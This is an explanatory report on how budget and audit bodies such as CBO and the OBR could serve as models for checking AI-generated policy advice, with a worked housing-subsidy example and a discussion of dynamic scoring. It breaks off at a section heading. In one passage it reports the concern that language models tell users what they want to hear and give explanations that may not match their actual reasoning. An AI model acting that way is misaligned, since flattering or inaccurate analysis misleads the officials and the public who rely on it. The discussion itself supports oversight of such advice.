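# Independent scoring bodies as models for verifying AI policy advice

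## What scrutiny bodies do, and why AI policy advice may need one

A scrutiny body is a public institution that checks government analysis or conduct on behalf of a legislature or the public. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. Other scrutiny bodies review regulators' reasons for new rules, or inspect how ministries run their programmes. They give policymakers a second source of analysis, from someone with less of a stake in the answer, but do not make policy themselves.

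People who make public decisions now get some of their analysis from AI systems. AI policy advice means a recommendation, forecast or impact analysis that an AI system has wholly or largely produced for them. It is unsettled whether scrutiny bodies could check such advice, and whether they still could if the system were more capable than its checkers.

These bodies address a problem much older than AI. Legislators mostly cannot do the analysis behind a law, and the people who can often want a particular result. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also earns revenue that depends on the rules for chip sales. Over the past century, Congress responded by creating its own offices, including the Congressional Budget Office and the Government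 Accountability Office. In 1972 it added the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them see what they are not being told.

Government departments have stakes too. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British case from before the current AI boom. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed much of the probation service to 21 private companies and promised to pay them by results. It forecast that the £3.7 billion reform would bring £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts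 early cost a further £467 million. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had correctly warned that the payment model could not work, but only in 2016, two years after the launch, and the ministry was free to carry on. The case therefore supports outside scrutiny only up to a point.

### Three jobs

Scrutiny bodies do three jobs that call for different evidence and different staff.

Estimating means producing a rival number, as the Congressional Budget Office does when it publishes its own figure for what a bill would cost. Such a published estimate is called a score. It usually concerns the public budget, and it measures the proposal against a baseline, the projection of what would happen without it. An independent fiscal institution, or fiscal council, is a non-partisan public body that produces or assesses budget forecasts and analysis, such as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility.

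Reviewing means judging an analysis that someone else has written. This is usually an impact assessment, which sets out the options, costs and benefits of a proposed rule or law before it is adopted. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews agencies' draft rules and the analysis behind them. A reviewer doesn't need its own estimate to object that an agency ignored an obvious alternative or counted a benefit twice.

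Auditing means inspecting how people run a system or programme. A country's supreme audit institution, its highest public audit office, does most of this work. The US one, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had compiled for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

An auditor and an estimator can reach different conclusions about the same forecast. If a ministry follows every procedure but still publishes a bad forecast, an auditor would pass the ministry, while an estimator would contradict its forecast. A careless ministry may also reach the right figure by luck.

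### How governments use AI in policy work

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total covers AI used for any purpose, so it is a poor guide to how often AI shapes policy. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions for the count, agencies certify that they use off-the-shelf commercial products but need not describe each use. If an analyst asks an office chatbot to compare two subsidy designs and pastes the answer into a memo, the inventory may not list that use separately.

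An AI model's output can reasonably be treated as advice, rather than clerical help, if it can change what a decision-maker believes about the options, the evidence or the likely effects. Translation and proofreading are clerical help. Similarly, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) argue in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that policymakers should disclose more about their use of a model as its role moves from the language of a text to its substance.

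Sorting public comments is harder to label as either clerical work or advice. US agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. Comments can number in the thousands, and agencies have long delegated the reading. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the clippings by category. Software that does the same is clerical. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg story by Stephen Lee excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in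 Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An official who reads only the tally is relying on the tool's classification to know what the public thinks, so the tally serves as advice even if the agency calls it something else.

The Department of Transportation has publicly gone furthest in using AI for drafting. In January 2026, Jesse Coburn of ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees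 that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee took this to mean that staff would become proofreaders. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

This is mostly not advice if officials settle what a rule should require and the model only puts it into regulatory prose. At the demonstration, though, the presenter typed in topic keywords and Gemini returned a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking (one attendee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing). A model that works from keywords has to supply the reasons for the rule, and perhaps its content, and both are matters of substance. There is also reason to doubt the scale of the plan, since two senior technology officials in the administration questioned the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it marketing.

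Tools that choose which rules to scrap plainly produce advice. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork. Another tool, SweetREX, came from associates of the Department of Government Efficiency working at the housing department, and was still in development in August 2025. According to Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any AI in rulemaking, SweetREX could pick the rules to cut, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion.

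In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026. It would analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, contains no provision for checking that advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system as a sitting member.

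### What changes when the adviser is an AI system

Officials have always relied on advisers they could not fully check, so the case for new scrutiny depends on how AI differs from earlier advisers. The most obvious difference is speed. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, agencies already hire contractors to review public comments, but AI changes how much they can delegate and how fast the work comes back. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* describes a similar change in legislation, where the Emirati government aims to speed up law-making by up to 70% with a system approved in April 2025. Even part of that speedup would strain any reviewer whose schedule assumes that drafts take months.

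Because AI writes quickly, it increases the amount of text that agencies must read, both from outside government and from within. *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen (Skerry, 2026), cites the Southern California air pollution authority, which rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Inside government, Ascher argues that an agency should generate no more text than its staff can properly read. He adds a stricter rule that officials should not use a model's output where checking it takes as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch. For example, a lawyer can readily confirm that a rule fits the holding of one case, but confirming that it fits all relevant precedent means doing the research again.

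Much of the argument over AI policy advice depends on how often that second situation arises. Skerry thinks it is the normal one, because a checker must verify every item the model relied on and look for what it left out, which would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Ascher is less pessimistic and suggests that an agency could run a model on the comments from past rulemakings and compare the model's summaries with its own. The agency could then learn how far to trust the model without redoing each new case. That seems right for recurring tasks with known answers, but a forecast for an untried policy has no known answer to compare it with.

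Officials may also be unable to follow the reasoning behind AI advice. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to make rules through reasoned decision-making, but Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida told Bloomberg that people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. A committee can question a human economist about her method and hold her to the answer. A model will also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is more generated text and may not match the process that produced the advice.

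AI advice raises a worry similar to the old one about interested experts. Ascher warns that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that a user can prompt one towards a conclusion without meaning to. A minister who wants savings may get an analysis that shows them, even without a lobbyist's involvement.

The remaining difference is the supplier, usually a private company with interests of its own. To learn what shaped a model's answers, a reviewer would want to know how the company trained it. Another Notice & Comment post identifies US procurement rules for commercial products as a major legal barrier to getting that information. Fourie and colleagues also note that a supplier can change its terms without notice, and that policymakers may come to rely on systems they do not control. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister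 said the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products (Narayan, 2026). He was talking about security testing, but the conflict of interest is the same when the product is advice.

None of this proves that a separate body is necessary. Ascher himself says that no single risk he lists is entirely new, since senior officials have always delegated to fallible subordinates and managed the danger through instructions and review. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has taken that route with a new AI policy, which requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. But the reviewer works for the department that wants the rule. The department's general counsel has asked for "good enough", and it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.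 Courts provide an outside check on rulemaking, but only once a rule exists and somebody sues. Advice that never becomes a rule, such as a costing in a minister's budget papers, may never come before a judge.

### A worked example: the housing proposal

In a fictional case, a housing ministry asks an AI system how to get more out of its budget, and the system recommends replacing a housing subsidy with a cash transfer. The recommendation comes with three claims: the change saves $2 billion over ten years, it houses 40,000 more families, and it is fairer.

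An estimator could test the $2 billion figure without examining the AI system or how it reached that figure. It would project the costs of the existing subsidy and the transfer over the decade, then compare them. No one can test the claim about 40,000 families until someone specifies a date and whether the number includes families who would have found a home anyway.

A reviewer would start from the ministry's document and ask whether the ministry considered repairing the subsidy instead of abolishing it, and whether the analysis allows for landlords raising rents once tenants have cash. The ministry can get fluent answers to such questions from the AI system within minutes, along with a dozen variants of the proposal, all of which the reviewer then also has to read.

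An auditor would want to know who wrote the prompt and what it said. If an official asked for a reform that saves money, the saving in the AI's answer partly reflects the request. But the U.S. Department of Transportation's policy is to delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, except for material that staff must move into official records. Running the prompt again might not reproduce a deleted output, since the same model can answer the same question differently on another day.

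The claim of fairness is different because estimates alone can't settle it. Suppose the transfer pays every eligible family the same amount. Families in cheap towns would gain and families in expensive cities would lose. An estimator could count both groups, but whether the result is fairer depends on what the ministry thinks it owes to each. A scrutiny body might still certify the proposal, meaning it would formally declare that the analysis meets a stated standard, but it would have to specify which of the three claims the certificate covers.

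## Producing an independent estimate: how the Congressional Budget Office and the Office for Budget Responsibility work

Budget offices already have two ways of checking claims like the $2 billion saving in the housing example. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) produces its own estimate for a bill. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) usually starts from a government department's draft estimate and questions the department until it can decide whether to endorse it. A body that checks AI policy advice could use either method. Producing an estimate from scratch takes more staff, while questioning someone else's estimate only works if officials can explain where it came from.

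### A US cost estimate, step by step

According to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. The exception is appropriation bills. CBO gives its figures for those to the Appropriations Committees without a written estimate. Committees and congressional leaders can also ask for estimates at other stages. An individual member can email a draft and, if the analysts have time, get a preliminary reaction by phone or email.

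CBO's analysts work from the text of the bill, because its wording determines who qualifies for a payment, how much they get and when it starts. CBO doesn't estimate the effects of budget resolutions, in which Congress sets overall targets for spending and revenue, because they contain no legislative language on specific proposals.

CBO then scores the bill against its baseline, which covers ten years and assumes that current law stays broadly the same. CBO generally uses the baseline it produces each spring, so bills that come up months apart have the same starting point. If a court ruling or final regulation changes the budget outlook before the next baseline, CBO includes the change in new estimates immediately.

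A conventional estimate accounts for people's likely responses to a change in the law, such as more people claiming a benefit, but holds the size of the economy fixed. By long-standing convention, it also leaves out the interest that the government would pay or save because the bill changed its debt. Politicians argue over both the choice of baseline and whether to count effects on growth.

If a bill amends the Internal Revenue Code, the main US tax statute, CBO must use revenue estimates from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The committee's staff rely on CBO's economic and revenue projections. For the climate provisions of a large 2022 budget law, the staff estimated the cost of clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the cost of grants. A single published score can therefore combine the work of two offices, which also have to agree on how the provisions affect each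 other.

CBO managers review a draft estimate before it is published, and the published version lists the reviewers as well as the analysts. CBO says it also checks for consistency by identifying in the estimate similar provisions it has scored in the same congressional session and explaining how far the new figure differs. For longer reports, the office often asks outside experts to comment on a draft.

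CBO sends a finished estimate to the bill's sponsor and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, and posts it online at about the same time. CBO aims for a figure in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. When the uncertainty matters, it describes in a separate passage what could make the result higher or lower.

CBO published 779 cost estimates in 2025, along with 102 reports, working papers and other analyses (CBO 2026). Its director, Phillip Swagel, reported in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* that it had published about 1,100 estimates in 2024 and had a staff of about 270. CBO nearly always finishes an estimate before a floor vote, but Swagel warned that it could not produce everything Congress asks for. At the end of 2025, CBO was still working on 270 estimates, nearly all for bills that committees had already approved.

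The committee rule limits this workload, which would matter even more if ministries drafted their proposals with AI. Anyone in Congress can write a bill, but CBO has to score it only after a committee has spent time on it and approved it. A body that had to score every AI-generated proposal would lack this filter.

CBO also publishes the code for some of its models. By April 2026 it had 25 repositories on GitHub, including code for ten models that it released that February. One of these projects tariff revenue, and another projects the balances of the Social Security trust funds. Someone who thinks a tariff estimate is too high can change an assumption, run the model again and see how much the estimate changes. But CBO only publishes code when practicable, and some of its models use tax and benefit records that it must keep confidential. Outsiders can therefore inspect its methods more easily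 than they can reproduce every figure.

### How the UK office certifies a costing

The OBR produces the official forecasts for the UK economy and public finances, which have to include the effects of new tax and spending measures. Departments draft the costings of those measures, and the OBR challenges them. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes this process for the October 2026 Budget. The tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions and other departments sent drafts, and the OBR requested changes to many of them or more information about them. The Treasury supplied an emerging package of measures on 25 September and its final decisions on 20 October, and the OBR finished its forecast two days later.

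Some of the OBR's questions about a costing concern how people and companies will respond to the policy. The Budget temporarily raised a tax on bank profits from 3% to 6%. The OBR estimated that this would bring in £1.5 billion, after subtracting £190 million that it expects the Treasury to lose as some banks move profits abroad.

The OBR also checks whether the government will do what the costing assumes. Several measures relied on hiring staff to pursue unpaid tax or benefit fraud, but the departments had no agreed budgets beyond 2028-29. The OBR therefore sought assurances that the work would be funded and would add to what the departments already did. It does not always learn of a problem in time. It had counted savings from 900 extra staff reviewing benefit cases, and learned that the department would not fund them beyond 2028-29 only after closing that part of the forecast.

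If the OBR is satisfied after challenging the costing, it certifies it as one of its ["reasonable, central estimates"]. The outcome is about as likely to be above a central estimate as below it, so a certified figure can turn out to be badly wrong even if the OBR was right to certify it.

The OBR rarely refuses to certify a costing. It lists ten Budgets and other fiscal statements from November 2017 to November 2023, and it certified every costing at eight of them. It declined three costings in October 2018 and two in March 2022. Scrutiny may still have been heavy, since a department can avoid a refusal by changing its draft. In October 2026 the OBR declined one costing because the government had adjusted the measure after the deadline. It had no concerns about the method, and used the government's own figure in the forecast until it could return to the measure. The three costings it declined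 in 2018 also went into the forecast, so a refusal serves as a warning to readers about a number but does not keep it out of the public accounts.

The OBR separately rates how uncertain each certified costing is. In October 2026 it rated seven measures as highly uncertain. The largest would tax foreign sovereign wealth funds and overseas public pension funds on more of their UK income, and the OBR expected it to raise about £0.7 billion in 2029-30. It had already cut the estimate significantly because the funds could restructure their assets to avoid the tax. It still rated the costing as highly uncertain because it had little data on what the funds own and could not tell how much they would restructure. The OBR certified the figure, which it thought was the best available, but told readers not to rely on it. A body that checks AI policy advice would also need to be able to certify an estimate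 as the best available while warning that it is highly uncertain.

The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) notes that the law and the charter governing its work bar the office from considering alternative policies or commenting on the merits of the government's choices. CBO, by contrast, regularly publishes options that Congress could consider. In the housing example, the OBR could question the cost of the cash transfer but could not point out that repairing the subsidy would be cheaper.

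A government could also try to avoid scrutiny by announcing a policy between forecasts. *Announcement of fiscally significant measures* describes the UK's "fiscal lock", which requires the OBR to tell Parliament's Treasury Committee if it thinks such a policy is fiscally significant, and then to report on its cost.

### How accurate the two offices have been

Both offices publish evaluations of their own forecasts. In its latest review, CBO (2026) compared its June 2024 projections with the results for fiscal year 2025. It had underestimated revenue by 6% and spending by 2%, so it overestimated the deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of gross domestic product (GDP, the size of the economy). The average error in comparable deficit projections for 1985 to 2024 was 1.1% of GDP. That average ignores whether each projection was too high or too low, so it can't reveal a bias. For 2024, CBO had instead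 underestimated the deficit, by 1.1% of GDP, but two years are far too few to rule out a bias.

Much of the 2025 error came from CBO's rule for projecting tariffs rather than from poor modelling. CBO assumes tariffs will stay as they are unless the administration has taken clear, official and public action to change them. In January 2025 it therefore projected $76 billion in customs duties. The administration that took office that month raised tariffs, and the government collected $195 billion. CBO counts the difference as an error. Excluding customs duties, its June 2024 projection of the deficit was off by $95 billion, or 0.3% of GDP.

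The OBR's recent errors have been larger and more one-sided. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) found that the UK government borrowed £152 billion in 2024-25, when the office had forecast £87 billion in March 2024. That forecast was too low by £65 billion, or 2.0% of GDP, and the one from a year earlier was too low by £66 billion. The OBR had also significantly underestimated borrowing for 2023-24 in its two-year and five-year forecasts. It attributes much of this to the 2022 energy price shock, which affected inflation and interest rates more, and for longer, than it expected. That is a fair explanation for any one year, but recent shocks have mostly increased borrowing, which matters to people who rely on these forecasts.

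CBO adjusts its projections for laws that Congress passed after it made them, while the OBR's £65 billion includes the effect of later decisions, such as a substantial increase in departmental spending in autumn 2024. These figures therefore don't show that CBO forecasts better.

Since 2010, the median gap between the OBR's three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts and the outcome has been £34 billion. Errors of this size matter when a government wants to know whether it will meet a budget target. In October 2026, the OBR expected the government to meet its main target with £15 billion to spare, but put the probability of success at only 56%.

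We can also learn little from these records about how accurate individual scores are. When CBO adjusts its projections for later laws, it uses the cost estimates for those laws, so errors in those estimates can't be separated from other errors in the total. CBO does review particular estimates when it has the data, but a score is an estimate of the difference between outcomes with a law and outcomes without it, and only one of the two can be observed.

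By June 2026, the UK's expansion of free childcare had 17% more users than the education department's target, and the OBR could see that spending was higher than it had originally expected. The OBR had also estimated that the policy would raise employment by 60,000. The higher take-up does not show whether that estimate was right, because some of the parents might have worked similar hours anyway.

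A forecast's total can also be fairly accurate when its components are far off. In July 2020 the OBR published a scenario in which the government would borrow £116 billion in 2024-25, which was £36 billion too low. The scenario had understated spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion, and the two errors mostly cancelled out.

### Scoring the $2 billion claim

The housing ministry's saving is also the difference between two large numbers, the cost of the subsidy and the cost of the transfer. Neither office could score the AI system's recommendation as it stands, because "Replace the subsidy with a cash transfer" doesn't specify who qualifies, how much they get, whether payments rise with rents, or what happens to families who already have the subsidy. An official could ask the system to fill in these details, but the ministry would then have to adopt the answers as its own proposal.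 The OBR has a similar problem when ministers announce an "ambition". It asks the Treasury whether the ambition is firm policy, and leaves it out of the central forecast if it isn't.

Once the ministry has committed to a design, a scrutiny body can rebuild nearly everything without the AI system:

| What the body needs | Where it can get it | Does it need the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the transfer | The ministry's written proposal | No |
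| Cost of keeping the subsidy | Spending records and the body's own baseline | No |
| Number of eligible families | Income and housing records | No, but it needs legal access |
| Share of families who will claim | Research on similar benefits | No, but the evidence may be weak |
| Effects on taxes and other benefits | Tax and benefit models | No |
| Assumptions behind the $2 billion | The system's prompts, outputs and any calculations | Yes |

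Access to records may be harder to get than access to the AI system. CBO has more than 20 data-use agreements with other agencies, and Congress passed two laws in 2024 to strengthen its access. Even so, Swagel reported that CBO had lost some of the data it used to model student aid, because the Department of Education had begun to get borrowers' incomes directly from the tax authority. The same information then counted as federal tax data, which CBO had no legal right to see for that purpose.

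Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the subsidy would cost $200 billion over ten years. The transfer would pay each family $9,900 a year, 2.5 million families would be eligible, and the AI system assumed that 80% of them would claim. The transfer would then go to 2 million families and cost $198 billion, which gives the $2 billion saving. If 81% claimed, it would cost about $200.5 billion, or $0.5 billion more than the subsidy. Evidence on how many people will claim a new benefit is rarely accurate to within one percentage point. The body might have to report that the reform would cost about as much as the subsidy, and that it couldn't tell which would be cheaper.

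An error that affects both programmes equally does less damage. If there were 3% more eligible families than expected and the cost of both programmes rose by 3%, the saving would change from $2 billion to $2.06 billion. The body should therefore spend most of its time on whatever differs between the two programmes, such as their effects on rents. The October 2026 Budget included about £1 billion a year in loans for first-time buyers, and the OBR judged the scheme too small to have more than a marginal effect on house prices. But a transfer of almost $20 billion a year might well push up rents, and if the payments were tied to rents, its cost would rise too.

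If the body estimated a loss of $0.5 billion, it would differ from the AI system by $2.5 billion. This would not prove that the system had made a mistake. When CBO's estimates differ from other people's, it looks for differences in the policies considered, the data, the reading of the research and the method. The AI system might, for instance, have counted lower interest on government debt, which CBO leaves out by convention. To find the cause, the body could put the system's assumptions into its own model one at a time and see how much of the gap each one closes. If the 80% claim rate closed nearly all of it, the ministry and the body would be disagreeing about evidence, and others could judge which side the evidence better supported. If a large gap remained after the body had matched every stated assumption, one side would have made an error or relied on an undisclosed assumption.

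Under the UK method, the scoring body would get to the claim rate sooner, because it would ask the ministry to defend it. But the officials may know only that the AI system supplied the number. They could ask the system for a justification and might get a good one, with studies the body could read. If they got nothing the body could check, the body would have grounds to decline to certify the costing, even if its own estimate was close to $2 billion.

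It should also ask how many versions the ministry tried. If the ministry had the system cost a dozen variants and submitted the one with the largest saving, that figure would probably be too high even if the system's errors were random, because choosing the largest estimate favours variants whose savings the system overestimated.

Agreement between the two figures would be reassuring, but how much depends on how the body produced its own. If the body used the ministry's records and its own evidence on claim rates, a match would be unlikely to result from a simple arithmetic error by the system. But if both figures relied on the same study of claim rates, an error in that study would make both wrong.

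## Choosing the baseline and the model: disputes over dynamic scoring

Two estimators can use the same records, make no arithmetic mistakes and still disagree about whether a bill saves money, because they measured it against different baselines or because only one counted its effects on the wider economy. The US Congress argued over both choices in 2025, when it passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. Estimates based on CBO's work range from a $4.7 trillion increase in deficits to a $366 billion reduction.

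### What a dynamic estimate adds

Unlike a conventional estimate, a dynamic estimate lets the size of the economy change. Lynch and Gravelle (2023), in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide, use the example of a rise in the corporate tax rate. Both kinds of estimate would account for companies borrowing more because the government taxes the returns on debt more lightly. Only a dynamic estimate would also account for companies investing less.

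The additional effects change the budget in several ways. A tax cut on wages may encourage people to work longer hours, and the government collects tax on the extra pay. A tax break for equipment may lead companies to invest more, which raises output and revenue in later years. But if the tax cuts increase the deficit, the government has to borrow more, which takes up savings that could have funded private investment (known as crowding out). The borrowing also pushes up interest rates, so the government pays more on the rest of its debt. Extra work and investment therefore make a tax cut cost less than its conventional estimate, while extra borrowing makes it cost more, and the Tax Policy Center's *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis* points out that the effect of borrowing is sometimes larger.

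The House of Representatives has changed its rules on dynamic estimates several times. In 1997 it allowed committee reports on major tax bills to include a dynamic estimate, for information only. From 2003 it required an economic analysis of every bill from its tax committee that amended the tax code, but these analyses gave general conclusions or ranges, never a single dollar figure. The current rule, first adopted in 2015, requires CBO and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation to include economic effects in their estimates of major bills "to the extent practicable", and to identify their critical assumptions. The House repealed the rule in 2019, reinstated it in 2023 and kept it in the rules it adopted in January 2025.

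A bill counts as major if its gross effect on the budget in any year reaches 0.25% of GDP, which was between $70 billion and $100 billion in 2024. CBO generally calculates the gross effect by adding up a bill's increases and decreases instead of letting them cancel. In *Dynamic Scoring*, Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) looked at roughly 2,700 CBO estimates published between 2019 and January 2024 and found very few above the threshold. But the chair of the House Budget Committee can also designate a spending bill as major, and the chair or vice chair of the Joint Committee on Taxation can do the same for a tax bill. A few senior politicians can therefore decide which smaller bills get a dynamic estimate.

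### The case for dynamic scoring and the case against it

Former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf, Dartmouth economist Heidi Williams and Glenn Hubbard, who once chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, argue that leaving an effect out of an estimate amounts to guessing that it is zero, though research suggests that it isn't zero for many policies.

They illustrate this with an effect that is equally likely to turn out as −1, 0, 1 or 2. An estimator who always leaves it out has a root mean square error (which penalises large misses more heavily) of 1.2. Always guessing the true average, 0.5, reduces the error to 1.1. Guessing −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the four cases gets the average slightly wrong but the order right, and the error falls to 0.6. Guessing −3, −1, 2 and 4 gets both the average and the order right but exaggerates the differences, so the error is 1.6, which is worse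 than leaving the effect out.

So dynamic scoring improves accuracy if estimators can tell the direction of an effect and don't exaggerate its size. Elmendorf and colleagues think estimators often can. Economists have studied some of the excluded effects, such as how taxes change the amount people work, more closely than many that conventional estimates include. In their starkest example, Congress admits more high-skilled immigrants. A conventional estimate would count the benefits these immigrants receive but not the taxes they pay, and would show a larger deficit. A dynamic estimate would include the taxes and show a smaller one.

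Legislators may also want to know the size of the economic effects for their own sake, because a bill's supporters tend to exaggerate its benefits and its opponents tend to dismiss them. The Joint Committee's staff estimated that the 2017 tax cuts would cost $1,456 billion under conventional scoring and $1,071 billion under dynamic scoring. The estimated economic effects offset $385 billion of the cost, a large amount but far too little for the tax cuts to pay for themselves.

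Deborah Lucas (2024), an MIT economist who discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution, concludes that the drawbacks of wider dynamic scoring would outweigh the benefits. She considers it invaluable that legislators who agree on little else use the same numbers in budget debates, and warns that this agreement is fragile. A conventional score measures what a policy costs the government and mostly avoids the question of how much good it does. Estimators can't avoid that question when they score an infrastructure bill dynamically, because the effect on growth depends on whether the projects are worthwhile. Some legislators believe such spending pays for itself and others consider it a waste, and Lucas doubts that expert opinion would move either group. Bills often leave out the details an estimator would need to judge which group is right.

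Immigration looks like the easiest part of the dispute to settle, and Lucas has a good answer here too. The conventional estimate is misleading because it counts one knock-on effect, the benefits, but omits the corresponding taxes. CBO could count both or neither without modelling the whole economy. Elmendorf and colleagues themselves describe an intermediate method that adds the taxes paid by the additional people and ignores most other economic effects.

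The objection that results depend heavily on the choice of model is harder to answer. Lynch and Gravelle report that the Joint Committee's staff estimated that a tax reform proposed in 2014 would increase GDP by 0.1% to 1.6%, depending on the model and its assumptions. CBO's analysis of the president's budget in 2016 produced 16 estimates between 0.7% and 2.8%.

Once the 2015 House rule led to single figures, the Joint Committee's staff averaged the results of their models. In 2017 they gave 40% of the weight to a growth model based on observed behaviour, 40% to a model in which people plan over their lifetimes, and 20% to one in which people plan over an infinite horizon. In 2018 the weights were 40%, 30% and 30%. In two estimates from 2015 they had used the growth model alone. If the three models produced estimates of $100 billion, $300 billion and $600 billion for the savings from growth,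 the 2017 weights would give $280 billion, the 2018 weights $310 billion, and the growth model alone $100 billion. The staff published the weights but not each model's result, so outsiders could not do this calculation for a real bill.

Political pressure could make this worse. In an interview for Brookings' summary of *Dynamic scoring*, Elmendorf said that Republicans have historically favoured dynamic scoring for tax cuts and Democrats for spending programmes. In Equitable Growth's *Fall 2015 Brookings Panel on Economic Activity Weblogging* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong, who worked at the Treasury in 1993, recalls a career official there complaining that each new set of political appointees ordered staff to score its policies according to its own exaggerated beliefs.

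As Elmendorf and colleagues reply, conventional estimates also involve contested assumptions and political pressure. But CBO's conventional estimators have much more practice. By Lucas's count, about 90 of its roughly 220 analysts work in the budget division and about 15 in the macroeconomic division. A new scrutiny body should probably establish a conventional score first, then publish dynamic estimates beside it for the few proposals large enough to need them.

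### One bill, several totals

The House passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 22 May 2025. In its conventional estimate, CBO projected that the bill would increase deficits by $2.4 trillion from 2025 to 2034, before interest. Interest on the additional borrowing would add $551 billion, for a total of $3.0 trillion.

The bill was easily large enough to require a dynamic estimate. CBO expected it to raise output by an average of 0.5% over the decade. American Action Forum's *CBO's Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* (2025) attributes the increase to 0.6% growth in the labour supply, mostly because of lower tax rates on earnings, and to provisions that would encourage investment, especially in oil and gas. The stronger economy would add $124 billion to revenue and $39 billion to spending, for a net saving of $85 billion.

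But CBO also expected the bill to raise the interest rate on ten-year government debt by an average of 0.14 percentage points. That increase would add $441 billion in interest on debt the government was going to have anyway, about five times the saving from growth.

News reports and think tanks gave the dynamic total as either $2.8 trillion or $3.4 trillion. Both are right. CBO's official total, in a statement that Claremont McKenna College reproduces, is $2.8 trillion. It includes the effect of higher rates on existing debt but, by convention, leaves out interest on the money borrowed to pay for the bill. CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* includes that interest too. (CRFB is the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.)

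| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034, $ billion | Official total | Total with all interest |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate before interest | 2,416 | 2,416 |
| Saving from economic growth | −85 | −85 |
| Higher interest rates on existing debt | 441 | 441 |
| Interest on the bill's own borrowing | left out | 551 |
| Further interest on that borrowing in the dynamic estimate | left out | 76 |
| **Total** | **2,772** | **3,399** |

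Whether growth lowers the bill's estimated cost depends on one row of this table, the one for interest rates. A model that ignored interest rates would have put the dynamic estimate at $2.3 trillion, slightly below the conventional one. With interest rates included, the dynamic estimate was $356 billion above the conventional one. Someone who wanted to show that growth made the bill cheaper could have done so without falsifying anything, by choosing a model that left out interest rates. Private groups and the White House published dynamic estimates both higher and lower than CBO's, partly because they treated borrowing differently.

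The dynamic estimate also came too late for the House, which had voted almost four weeks earlier. The House rule requires the analysis only as far as practicable.

In early 2026 CBO published new estimates for the law as enacted. According to CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, growth would now save $280 billion through 2034, and higher interest rates would cost $405 billion. The dynamic total, including all interest, was $4.2 trillion, compared with a conventional estimate of $4.1 trillion. Economic effects still made the law more expensive, but by $125 billion instead of the $432 billion CBO had estimated for the House bill. Some of this difference comes from changes to the bill, so it is a poor measure of how much CBO's view of the economy had changed.

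The $4.7 trillion in the title covers 2026 to 2035. Congress had used a period that began in fiscal year 2025, which had only three months left when it passed the law. Most of the tax cuts would not start until 2026, so replacing 2025 with 2035 added about half a trillion dollars to the estimate.

### Who chose the Senate's baseline

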